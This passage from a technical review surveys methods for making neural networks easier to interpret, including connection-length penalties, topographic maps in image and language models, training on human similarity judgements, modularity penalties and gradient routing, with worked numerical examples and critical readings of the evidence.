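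The row for L1 and swaps gives a rough idea of that variation. Swaps do not change the plain L1 penalty or the function the network computes, so this network should differ from the L1 network little more than a second L1 run would. It did 0.39 better on loops and 0.31 worse on lines. The full method's lead of 1.07 on loops is larger than these differences, but it is only moderate evidence because there is only one network per method.

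The more consistent result is that circuits in networks with the distance penalty contain less than half as many connections as those in the L1 network. Even so, the search was hardly faster, taking 94 seconds compared with 95 for the ordinary network. Swapping also made training considerably longer and used about 1.5 times the memory.

Nainani also warns that the penalty could make a network so sparse that its few remaining units are all polysemantic. This is a serious worry for large models. The penalty tends to leave many units unused, and the crescent network ended up with only six useful ones, but Gao and colleagues' sparse models improved when they had more units to divide their concepts among. Neither Nainani nor Liu and colleagues measured whether the penalty increases or reduces superposition.

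### Recurrent networks that resemble small brains

The distance penalty has attracted more interest in neuroscience, where researchers want to explain modular wiring. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a recurrent network, which updates the same units at every time step through connections among them. They placed 400 units on a 20 × 20 grid and trained the network on 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. About 100 units remained important, most of them near the middle of the grid. Units that took part in the same tasks sat close together, forming something like brain regions.

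To check this, the researchers grouped units by the tasks they took part in and counted how many had no neighbour from their own group. They compared this count with the counts from 10,000 random rearrangements of the important units. The network with the wiring cost had far fewer isolated units than its random versions, while the L1 network and the one without a penalty looked random, as expected. A harder test, which *Growing Brains* does not include, would first sort the L1 network's units by swapping.

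With the units on a grid, the wiring cost also gave a better balance between accuracy and sparsity than L1. But the two methods performed about equally when the units were in a single line, or when the tasks were a harder set of 84. Arranging the units in space therefore seems to reduce performance little compared with L1, but it does not reliably improve sparsity.

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues had meanwhile developed spatially embedded recurrent neural networks, which add a second constraint. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes their system as a very simplified model of the brain that developed some of the same characteristics under physical constraints. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, give the penalty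 as

$$\sum |W \odot D \odot C|,\qquad C = e^{S^{-1/2}WS^{-1/2}}$$

$W$ holds the weights, $D$ holds the distances between units, and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. $S$ holds each unit's total connection strength and is used to scale the weights so that strongly connected units don't dominate. $C$, called communicability, adds up all the routes between two units, with longer routes counting less. If two units are connected only through a third, with a scaled weight of 0.5 on each step, their communicability is 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125. The penalty is therefore highest for a long, strong connection between units that many other routes also join.

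The networks had 100 units arranged in a 5 × 5 × 4 box and had to remember a goal's location through a delay, then choose the option closer to it. Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of each type at increasing penalty strengths and reported those that passed 90% accuracy. The spatial networks were more modular than the L1 networks. The same was true of networks trained to recognise spoken digits using spiking units, which send brief pulses as brain cells do.

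Sheeran and colleagues call the wiring "readily interpretable", meaning that the constraints predict where the strong connections lie. The prediction is loose, since the correlation between a connection's strength and its length was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end. It also doesn't show what the units compute. Sheeran and colleagues list mixed selectivity, in which a single unit responds to several variables, among the brain-like features that these networks develop. Penalizing connection length can thus make a network's layout more like a brain's while its units remain hard to describe.

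Later work has mostly focused on how closely the networks resemble brains. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses the measured positions of real neurons instead of an artificial grid. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that only the spatially embedded networks predicted brain-imaging data, and that this depended on placing the brain regions correctly. A network can pass these tests of similarity to the brain without being easy to interpret.

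### No language model so far

Liu and colleagues ended their first paper by asking whether one could finetune a large language model with a penalty on connection length. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no language model trained this way. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and adds procedures for finding the modules automatically. Larger networks would need such automation, because nobody can inspect a plot of millions of weights by eye.

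The closest work on language is *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026), which cites brain-inspired modular training but instead limits how attention heads exchange information. In its 29-million-parameter models, full separation lowers performance by 8%, and an intermediate setting lowers it by 2.5%. These figures do not measure the effect of penalizing connection length.

The one small transformer that Liu and colleagues trained suggests why the step is difficult. All layers use the same residual stream, so they must share one ordering of its positions, and an arrangement that shortens one layer's connections may lengthen another's. They also removed layer normalisation because it works against sparsity. Removing it caused no trouble with two layers, but they did not try more. The task was to infer a multiplier from one example and apply it to a new number. Even here, the network encoded the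 multiplier jointly in pairs of units, not in any single unit. A language model has far more to store, so a penalty on connection length would probably have to be combined with a wider network or a limit on activity before units had single meanings.

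## Arranging units in a map, and testing whether the network becomes more human-like

Researchers can also bring related units together without penalising connection length, by training neighbouring units to behave alike. This gives a layer a topography like that of the visual cortex. Researchers have already applied this constraint to language models, unlike the penalty on connection length.

### Blurring the weights

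Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, place the units of a layer on a sheet that is as close to square as possible. Each unit brings its incoming weights with it, so the sheet is really a stack of maps, one per input, and each map shows how strongly that input feeds every unit. Deb and colleagues blur the maps by shrinking them to a third of their height and width and enlarging them again. They then add a term called TopoLoss to the training loss, which is lowest when the maps match their blurred versions:

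$$\text{total loss}=\text{training loss}-\frac{\tau}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(C_i,B_i),\qquad \cos(C,B)=\frac{C\cdot B}{\lVert C\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

Here $C_i$ is one map, $B_i$ is its blurred version, $N$ is the number of maps and $\tau$ sets the strength of the constraint. The function $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional.

For example, suppose four units stand in a row and one input feeds them with weights 1, 0, 1 and 0. A simple blur that averages the first two weights and the last two gives 0.5 everywhere, so the cosine similarity between the original and blurred weights is about 0.71. Swapping the middle two units changes the weights to 1, 1, 0 and 0, which the blur leaves unchanged, so the similarity rises to 1. The network still computes the same function. But the blur also leaves weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1 unchanged, so a network can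 lower this loss by making neighbouring units redundant as well as by sorting them.

### Smoothing activations and attention

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, smooth the activations of a small language model instead of its weights. They put the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP part on a 28 × 28 grid and add the term

$$SL = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\mathrm{corr}(r,d)\big)$$

where $r$ holds the correlation between the activations of each pair of units and $d$ holds the inverse of the distance between them. The term is 0 when correlation tracks closeness perfectly and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. Rathi and colleagues had to shuffle the grid positions differently in every layer. Without this step, the model lowered the loss by passing one spatial pattern from layer to layer.

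Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, build the map into the attention mechanism, with no extra loss. In an ordinary attention head, each number in a query multiplies one number in a key. In what they call spatial querying, each number in the key multiplies the sum of a small patch of the query. The full equation is

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QMK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V\,W^O_{\text{local}}$$

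where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is a scaling constant, and $M$ is a table of zeros and ones that marks which query positions belong to each patch. Suppose a query is (2, −1, 3) and the patches are positions 1 and 2, positions 2 and 3, and positions 1 and 3. The pooled query is (1, 2, 5). A key of (1, 0, 0) now gives a product of 1, where an ordinary head would give 2. A query position can no longer act without its neighbours, so training favours neighbours that carry related information.

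The last matrix, $W^O_{\text{local}}$, does the same for the head's outputs. Each output connects only to values within a small circle, whereas in an ordinary head it connects to every value. This change is called spatial reweighting. Binhuraib and colleagues also use a single attention head per layer, because with several heads, each would have had its own map.

Later projects applied these methods to other kinds of model. Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Topographic constraints shape brain-like component structure in auditory models*, added TopoLoss to a network that recognises words, speakers and background sounds. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, built Topo-Omni from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an already trained model that handles images, sound and text. After each layer they inserted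 a matrix that converts the activations into positions on a sheet, and a second matrix that converts them back. They joined the sheets of all layers into one. Then they finetuned the model on 4,364 videos, training it to keep producing its original captions while a loss term like that of Rathi and colleagues smoothed the sheet.

### What a map costs

Most of these models lose a little capability:

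| Work | Test | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and colleagues | validation loss (lower is better) | 2.966 | 3.075 |
| Binhuraib and colleagues, one layer, querying only | sentiment of film reviews | 83% | 81% |
| Binhuraib and colleagues, one layer, querying and reweighting | sentiment of film reviews | 83% | 75% |
| Binhuraib and colleagues, 16 layers | GLUE, a set of language tasks | 76.9 | 75.3 |
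| Al-Tahan and colleagues, average of four strengths | environmental sounds | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Al-Tahan and colleagues, average of four strengths | spoken commands | 86.7% | 87.3% |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | OmniBench, questions on images and sound | 43.7% | 43.8% |

The gap in the first row means the topographic model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average ($e^{-0.109}\approx 0.90$). The GLUE row understates how much the Topoformer design lowers the score, because the model without a map also has only one attention head per layer. An otherwise similar model with several heads scored 78.1, so the whole design lowers the score by 2.8 points. The least surprising result is that Topo-Omni's performance did not drop, since it began as a capable model and was trained to imitate itself.

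For image networks, Deb and colleagues compared TopoLoss with earlier topographic methods. When they placed the maps where one of these, TDANN, had them, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 3% from an ordinary network, compared with 6% for TDANN. At $\tau = 50$, the strongest setting, TopoLoss lost 25%. Deb and colleagues also mention a "1-2% performance overhead" in preliminary tests, but this may refer to computing time, because the phrase comes from a passage on how easily others could add the loss to larger models. The measured drops are therefore a safer guide to the loss in accuracy. Their small language models did about as well as ordinary ones on a test of grammar.

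### Fewer dimensions

A map changes a network's representations as well as their layout. Deb and colleagues measured effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary:

$$\text{effective dimensionality}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along one direction. Four independent units that vary equally have $\lambda$ values of 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives 16/4 = 4. If the units become two identical pairs, the values are 2, 2, 0 and 0, which gives 16/8 = 2. The blur allows this redundancy. Across the image and language networks, those with smoother maps tended to have lower dimensionality, while accuracy was not significantly related to dimensionality.

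The redundancy also makes the networks easier to compress. TopoNets lost less performance than ordinary networks when Deb and colleagues removed the smallest weights. The researchers could also shrink the mapped layers of a language model by 80%, which cut its total parameters from 125.6 million to 102.3 million, with little loss of performance when the map was strong.

Having fewer dimensions could make a network harder to interpret. In the toy models of superposition, features overlapped because there were more of them than dimensions. If a topographic network stores the same number of features in fewer dimensions, they have to overlap more. Effective dimensionality can't show whether this happens, because it counts directions of variation, not features.

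### Reading the map

Ideally a person could look at the map and see what each region does. Binhuraib and colleagues tested their 16-layer model with eight sets of 76 sentences, each set split between two kinds, such as sentences about animate and inanimate things. Some patches of the map responded clearly more strongly to one kind than the other when the sentences differed in animacy, in concrete versus abstract meaning, or in sight versus movement. Differences in grammar produced only weak patches.

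The overall pattern of activity, though, was nearly the same for both kinds of sentence, and the patches were small deviations from it. A simple classifier could tell the sentences apart about as well from the ordinary model's activations, so the map displayed information that the ordinary model also contained. Binhuraib and colleagues say that the map's dimensions "were not easily interpreted" and that polysemantic units remain a problem.

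This is expected from how these methods work. If two neighbouring units both respond to dates and to city names, their activations can correlate perfectly and the map can be smooth, although neither unit has a single meaning. A layer in which every unit had its own unrelated meaning would score badly on the measure that Rathi and colleagues use, because neighbouring units would not correlate. A map can be smooth and have monosemantic units only if neighbouring units represent concepts that tend to occur together.

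Smoothing also makes maps look tidier. Rathi and colleagues found clusters of units that responded more strongly to verbs or to nouns. The clustering was only moderate at the level of individual units, but it became strong once they averaged nearby units to imitate a brain scanner, which cannot resolve single neurons. Someone inspecting units one at a time would see the weaker pattern.

### A direct test of readability

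The most direct test comes from Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. They trained nine image transformers to recognise 100 classes, with three random seeds at each of three strengths of topography. They call their penalty TopoLoss too, but it adds up the squared differences between the weights of adjacent units:

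$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}}=\alpha\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2$$

Unlike the cosine version, this penalty also falls when all the weights shrink, so a network can partly satisfy it without any sorting.

Ranka and colleagues scored each unit's selectivity for the classes on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 at the strongest setting, a difference well within the noise. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. Like all class-based selectivity measures, this one would give a low score to a unit that clearly detects wheels, but it provides no evidence that the units became easier to describe.

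They also tested whether a few units have a large influence on a prediction. For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 units that the class activates most. They copied those units' activations from an image of the class into an image of something else and measured how much the network's output changed. Then they divided this by the change from copying 16 random units. The ratio was 1.68 without the penalty, 2.27 at the middle setting and 2.79 at the strongest. They conclude that topography affects circuits even though it leaves single units unchanged.

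The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. Ranka and colleagues report $p<0.0001$, but their test treats 60 combinations of class and seed as independent, even though the 20 classes in each network share all of its weights. Comparing the three seeds directly gives $p=0.082$. It is also doubtful that the map is responsible for the rise in the ratio. If the map were concentrating a class's influence in one place, the 16 units should have moved closer together as the ratio grew. They were only 6% closer together at the strongest setting than without the penalty, and at the middle setting the distance hardly changed even though the ratio rose.

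Ranka and colleagues also fitted sparse autoencoders and found about 11% fewer active features at the strongest setting. This result is hard to use because they describe an autoencoder that allows 32 active features at a time but report more than 1,100. Most of the variation between networks was also associated with the networks' accuracy.

### Steering and switching off a region

A map might still help people intervene in a network, because it puts the units they want to change in one place. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this on the face region of Topo-Omni. They showed the model videos of faces and of other things and computed the difference between the average activations:

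$$v_{\text{face}}=\bar a_{\text{face}}-\bar a_{\text{other}}$$

Adding this difference to 15% of the face-selective units made the model identify nearly every input as a face. The same method worked much less well for bodies, scenes and objects. When the researchers suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the image part of the model, its ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, but it kept most of its accuracy on the other categories. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects barely affected face identification.

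So the face units affect the model's output. But AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can find and switch off selective units in ordinary models in much the same way. The map gathers the units into a compact area, but researchers still need labelled faces to find it. The units are also less specialised than the word "region" suggests. Their face selectivity, measured by an index called $d'$, was 0.36. If responses to faces and to other things each followed a bell curve, then at that $d'$ a random response to a face would exceed a random response to something else only about 60% of the time.

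### Predicting brain recordings

Most work on topography aims to model the brain, so researchers usually measure how well a weighted sum of a network's units predicts brain activity. Deb and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 for their smaller image network and 0.63 for a larger one, adjusted for noise in the recordings, compared with 0.54 for TDANN. TDANN is also topographic and was trained without labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the map.

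Comparisons with a matched ordinary model do, and they show almost no effect:

- Topo-Omni predicted the responses of 12 visual areas about as well as the same model finetuned without the map. The correlations never differed by more than 0.005. In the one area with a statistically significant difference, the map made the prediction slightly worse.
- In the auditory networks of Al-Tahan and colleagues, the prediction curves for the ordinary network and for every strength of topography lay almost on top of each other, on recordings from two groups of listeners.
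- Binhuraib and colleagues recorded five people reading 1,000 sentences. The main patterns in their brains' language areas matched patterns in the Topoformer, and matched those in an ordinary model about equally well.
- Rathi and colleagues found their language model on a par with its ordinary counterpart on brain benchmarks.

The method of prediction helps to explain this, because a weighted sum can undo a rotation that turns readable units into blends. If $z$ holds a layer's activations, $w$ the weights of the sum and $R$ the rotation, then

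$$(Rw)\cdot(Rz)=w\cdot z,\qquad \lVert Rw\rVert=\lVert w\rVert$$

The second equation matters because researchers usually add a penalty on the size of $w$ to avoid overfitting. Rotation leaves this penalty unchanged too, so the fitted prediction and its score stay the same. Topo-Omni's sheet is close to such a case, since one matrix converts each layer into the sheet and another converts it back. The match isn't exact because AlKhamissi and colleagues used only the 10% of units most selective for each category.

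A higher score for predicting brain responses is no better evidence than an equal one that a network is easy to interpret. The score can rise because the network carries more information about the stimuli, or because a weighted sum can extract that information more easily, and both can happen without any unit having a clear meaning. Even an untrained Topoformer predicted brain responses better than chance. A network that matches the brain well may also be hard to interpret because the brain is, since Binhuraib and colleagues found the map in the human language areas as hard to interpret as the one in their model.

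### A difference that the scores missed

Al-Tahan and colleagues also looked for a difference that prediction accuracy would not show. Other researchers had broken down recordings from the surface of the human auditory cortex into 15 components, patterns of response that add up to the recorded activity. Some are interpretable, such as those that respond more strongly to speech or music. Al-Tahan and colleagues applied a similar analysis to their networks, using the same 165 sounds. The ordinary network needed 26 components to explain 80% of the variation in its activations, while the network with $\tau=25$ needed 20.

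They then paired each brain component with the most similar network component, and the pairs matched better in the topographic networks. The improvement was significant at $\tau=5$ and $\tau=50$ but not quite at $\tau=25$ ($p=0.07$), so it did not grow steadily with the strength of the map. It persisted when they gave every network 25 components, so it did not come only from having fewer components. The speech and music components also had cleaner preferences in the topographic networks than in the ordinary one, but the song component was poor in both.

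This is the best evidence here that a map makes a network's representations more brain-like. It also shows that the prediction score reveals little about those representations, since networks with different internal components had nearly identical scores. The gain in readability is modest. Twenty components are easier to describe than 26, but each is a weighted combination of many units, and finding these combinations takes a separate analysis after training, as with a sparse autoencoder. The result also comes from only one architecture and one set of sounds.

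### Training on human judgements

If the aim is a network that groups things as people do, researchers can train for that directly. A common kind of data comes from showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. A network's own answer follows from the lists of numbers, $z_a$, $z_b$ and $z_c$, that it assigns to the pictures. The probability that it picks $c$ is

$$p(c\text{ is odd})=\frac{e^{z_a\cdot z_b}}{e^{z_a\cdot z_b}+e^{z_a\cdot z_c}+e^{z_b\cdot z_c}}$$

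which is high when $a$ and $b$ are more alike than either is to $c$. Suppose a network represents a dog as (2, 0), a wolf as (1, 1) and a truck as (0, 1). The three products are 2 for the dog and wolf, 0 for the dog and truck, and 1 for the wolf and truck. The network picks the truck with a probability of about 0.67. If nine people in ten pick the truck, training shifts the numbers to raise this probability.

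Muttenthaler and colleagues train image networks on human similarity judgements in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. People judge similarity at several levels of abstraction at once. They see two terriers as more alike than a terrier and a poodle, and a dog and a fish as more alike than a dog and a truck. The researchers collected a dataset called Levels for the project.

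Training on human judgements and training with topography cannot be ranked on one scale, because the topographic studies above mostly measure human-likeness with brain recordings. But training on judgements should do more to make a network's similarities human-like, because it changes them directly. Arranging units in a map changes them only as a side effect, and Topo-Omni's brain scores barely moved. Any gain from training on judgements should be tested on new pictures, and preferably on a different task, since a network usually improves on the measure it is trained on.

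Training on judgements does not by itself make the units readable either. In the example, the first unit tracks animals, with activations of 2 for the dog, 1 for the wolf and 0 for the truck. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees changes the three lists to (1.41, 1.41), (0, 1.41) and (−0.71, 0.71). All three products stay the same, so the network gives the same answers and has the same loss. But the first unit now has an activation of 0 for the wolf, and the second responds to the truck as well as to both animals.

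Researchers could combine the judgements with a constraint that makes individual units matter. For example, a rule against negative numbers, like the one in Sparse CLIP, would exclude this rotation because the rotated truck has a negative number in its list. Adding a limit on the number of active units would go further, because the original lists have four nonzero numbers and the rotated ones have five.

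## Training a network to split into modules

Similarity judgements shape a layer as a whole. Researchers can also train a network to divide into parts that a person can study one at a time. This only helps if each part has its own function.

### Separate wiring and separate jobs

A network is structurally modular if its weights divide its units into modules, which the normalised cut measures. It is functionally modular if different groups of units do different jobs.

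The two can come apart even in a very small network. Suppose a network receives four numbers and has two jobs, to compute $x_1+x_3$ and $x_2+x_4$. For simplicity, its units pass on their sums unchanged. Group A reads only $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its two units hold $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. Group B does the same with $x_3$ and $x_4$. The outputs are

$$y_1=\tfrac12(A_1+A_2+B_1+B_2),\qquad y_2=\tfrac12(A_1-A_2+B_1-B_2)$$

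For the inputs 3, 1, 2 and 5, group A holds 4 and 2, group B holds 7 and −3, and the outputs are 5 and 6, both correct. No connection joins the inputs of one group to the units of the other, so this layer is perfectly modular in structure. But each job needs both groups. Switching off group A, for example, changes the outputs to 2 and 5, which are both wrong.

Conversely, two groups of units may have strong connections between them and still do separate jobs, if the units that send signals from one group to the other are silent whenever the receiving group is active.

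A network's functional modularity has to be measured separately from its structural modularity. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), a study of recurrent networks, computes a score for each and also measures how strongly each group of units prefers one of two outputs. The most common test of function is simpler. Researchers switch off a group of units and see which tasks the network performs worse.

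### How modular ordinary networks are

The early studies looked at networks that were not trained to be modular. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which Filan and colleagues' 2021 study replaced, trained small image classifiers, removed 90% of their weights, and compared each one with 320 copies whose weights were shuffled. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing had a lower normalised cut than every one of their copies, as did seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits. Of the ten trained on small photographs, only one did, and five were less modular than all of their copies. The photograph networks had learned much less, with an accuracy of only about 42%.

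Filan and colleagues later repeated the measurement with 12 groups. Their figures make it possible to estimate how much of the effect comes from sparsity alone:

| Network | Cut before pruning | Cut after pruning | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on digits | 10.024 | 8.880 | 1.14 |
| Shuffled copies of the digit networks | 10.165 | 9.183 | 0.98 |
| Trained on random images with random labels | 10.289 | 9.336 | 0.95 |

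The cut fell about 86% as much in the shuffled copies as in the real networks, and for clothing the figure was 88%. The networks in the last row learned nothing because no rule connects the images to the labels, but pruning still lowered their cut nearly as far. Most of the drop therefore comes from having few weights, and a small part comes from training.

Even after pruning, the digit networks were not modular in any everyday sense. Their cut of 8.88 over 12 groups means that on average about 74% of a group's connection strength leads outside the group, compared with about 86% in an untrained network.

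The remainder does depend on learning. When Filan and colleagues reduced the random set to 3,000 images, networks could memorise it, and all ten trained without dropout (which switches off random units during training) then had a lower cut than their 50 shuffled copies. Memorising random labels does not obviously involve separate jobs, so this result is a reason not to infer a division of labour from clustered weights. Another experiment supports the same caution. The researchers expected a network trained on both digits and pictures of vertical lines to use a region for each, and so to be more modular than a network trained on either alone. Its cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone.

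The 2020 paper also reports an early test of function, in which the researchers divided one network into ten modules and switched off each module's units in one layer at a time. Switching off some of these sets of units lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and by more than switching off any of 100 random sets of the same size. So some modules matter, but the researchers warn that the test provides "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

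### Penalising connections between groups

Filan and colleagues tried two ways to make networks more modular. One was a penalty on certain eigenvalues of the connection matrix, which are small when a network splits easily. In a small network that classified shrunken images of digits, the penalty and pruning together gave a cut of 5.51, compared with 7.11 for pruning alone; a lower cut means the network splits more easily. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, which they describe as a small loss, though the network made over 50% more errors.

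The other method changes only the starting weights. It gives each hidden unit one of ten random tags, then multiplies the weights between units with different tags by 0.6 and those between units with the same tag by 4.6. This keeps the average size of the weights the same, because one pair in ten shares a tag ($0.9\times0.6+0.1\times4.6=1$). After ordinary training and pruning, the digit networks had a cut of 5.75 and were 98.3% accurate, compared with 8.88 and 98.4% for the usual starting weights. This method seems to offer the better trade-off, although it had much less effect on convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

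Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, put a penalty on connections between groups directly into the training loss. A longer study followed from Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. It measures clusterability as the share of squared weights that stay inside a group:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{in the same group}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2},\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}-\lambda C$$

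Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the constraint. If a matrix has weights of 3 and 2 inside its groups and two weights of 1 between them, $C$ is 13/15, or about 0.87. Scaling every weight by the same factor doesn't change $C$, so a network can't satisfy the constraint just by shrinking its weights, whereas shrinking them does lower an L1 penalty.

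When a clustering algorithm split an ordinary image network into two groups, $C$ was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random groups. Golechha and colleagues mostly used four groups for training. They first let the algorithm choose which units went together, but this brought no lasting gain, so they put neighbouring units in the same group instead. Training therefore determines what each group computes, but not which units belong to it.

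A small transformer trained this way on modular addition became completely clusterable and still solved the task. In image networks, an ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the clustered network's, ranging from 33% to 90% more across the ten image classes. Part of this difference comes from measuring circuits by parameter count. A fully clustered matrix with four groups has lost three quarters of its connections, so almost any circuit in it will contain fewer weights, just as edge counts favour weight-sparse models.

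### Whether the clusters specialise

The 2024 paper reported that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the image classes. The 2025 study compared the clusters with groups of units in ordinary networks and, as a result, kept the claim about size but withdrew the claim about specialisation.

The researchers ran each network with only one cluster switched on, to test whether that cluster was sufficient to recognise a class, and then with only that cluster switched off, to test whether it was necessary. In the clustered image network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. However, the ordinary network's groups also specialised in particular classes, so the penalty had not produced the specialisation.

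Language models showed hardly any specialisation, with or without the penalty. Golechha and colleagues finetuned Gemma, a small open model from Google, on chemistry problems and found that its clusters did not specialise in different categories of problem. The model also performed better without the penalty. In GPT-2 and Pythia, finetuned on Wikipedia text, one cluster could rarely handle an example alone. An earlier version of the paper had reported more promising results, with most examples needing only one or two of a modular model's four clusters, while many needed three or four in an ordinary model.

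As Golechha and colleagues say, the network may still be specialised at a finer grain than four clusters. The small example above suggests another possible reason for the result. They apply the penalty to each weight matrix separately, so a network can satisfy it perfectly in one matrix and recombine the groups in the next. In a transformer, attention can also move and mix information between the clustered MLP matrices.

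Golechha and colleagues also argue that clustering shrinks the space in which a layer can store features. The number of nearly independent directions that a layer of $n$ units can hold grows roughly like $e^{cn}$, for some constant $c$. If each feature has to stay inside one of $k$ equal groups, the number grows more like $k\,e^{cn/k}$. With $cn=20$ and four groups, that is about 600 directions instead of 485 million. But the argument assumes that features stay inside a group, and the penalty on a single matrix doesn't prevent the network from spreading a feature across all four groups and reading it back later.

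Modules may also need to be almost completely disconnected before they specialise in different jobs. Béna and Goodman studied toy networks with built-in modules and, according to Zhang's summary, found specialisation only at extreme structural modularity. This is plausible because even a few connections can carry useful information. If two modules have 100 units each, keeping only 1% of the 10,000 possible connections from one to the other still leaves 100, and a module needs just one to pass on a yes-or-no answer. Either module can keep relying on the other unless the connections between them carry too little information for the task.

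### Noise that makes mixing expensive

Modules can also emerge without a penalty on the wiring between groups. Earlier work produced them by penalizing connection length, and *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports a similar effect from noise. The researchers trained a network to compute four independent functions of its inputs while adding random noise to each unit. The weights split into four clear clusters when the noise grew with a unit's activity, as it does in brain cells, but not when its size was the same regardless of activity.

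A rough calculation suggests why noise that grows with a unit's activity would favor separate units. Suppose the noise is a tenth of a unit's activity, and a network has to carry one signal of strength 10 and another of strength 1. On separate units, the noise is 1 and 0.1, so both signals are clear. On a shared unit, the activity is 11 and the noise is 1.1, which is larger than the weaker signal. If the noise were constant, sharing a unit would not increase it.

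The clusters in this experiment probably match the task's four functions, because the functions are unrelated and mixing them has no benefit. Text does not divide into independent parts like this, so the result is weak evidence about whether a language model would split into modules, or what each module would do.

### Sending the learning to a chosen place

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) divide the network into modules by choosing which part learns from which data.

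Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. An algorithm called backpropagation computes gradients by working backwards from the loss through the network. Cloud and colleagues multiply the signal by a mask at chosen points on the way back:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

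Here $L$ is the loss, the sum runs over every unit $u$ that receives input from unit $v$, and $\alpha$ is the mask for the current piece of data. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient, and if every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. For example, suppose two units have gradients of 0.5 and −0.4, and the mask for a text about biology is 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. The weights leading into the first unit change as usual, but those leading into the second are not updated on this text. The mask only affects learning, so both units still contribute to the prediction.

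In the first experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild them. They let the digits 0 to 4 update the network only through the first 16 numbers, and 5 to 9 only through the other 16, with an L1 penalty on all 32. They then trained a separate network to rebuild every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same picture every time. This held over 20 runs. The separation is impressive because a network trained on only five of the digits normally learns to rebuild the other five as well.

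They also gave a meaning to a single number in the residual stream, whose individual numbers normally mean nothing. While training a 303-million-parameter language model, they blocked learning through every number except one in layers 6 to 18 whenever the next token was " California". Afterwards, the tokens most closely tied to that number were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida", with "Sacramento" a little further down. Adding a value to that number steered the model towards writing about California.

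Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this spread to related data. It makes labelling easier, since labelling a few tokens brings in a whole topic, but the researchers don't fully control the topic. They chose California and got something closer to American states. The list of tokens doesn't show whether the rest of the stream still carries information about California.

Absorption matters most when the aim is to remove an ability. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added extra units to some layers, directed the learning from selected tokens in the forest stories mainly to those units, and deleted the units after training. A short round of finetuning on other stories repaired the damage. They report that when only some of the forest stories had labels, the method worked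 better than leaving the labelled stories out of training. A likely reason is that a model trained without the labelled stories still learns about forests from the unlabelled ones, whereas routing puts much of that learning in the deleted units. They report that the method also scales to a model with 0.7 billion parameters.

Deleting a module is a stronger test of function than any in the clusterability studies, because it shows that an ability the researchers named in advance was mostly in that module. But it doesn't make the module's units any easier to interpret.

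### Networks built from experts

A mixture of experts has modules built into its architecture. A layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each input. The router's choices are visible, so a researcher can collect the inputs sent to one expert and look for what they have in common.

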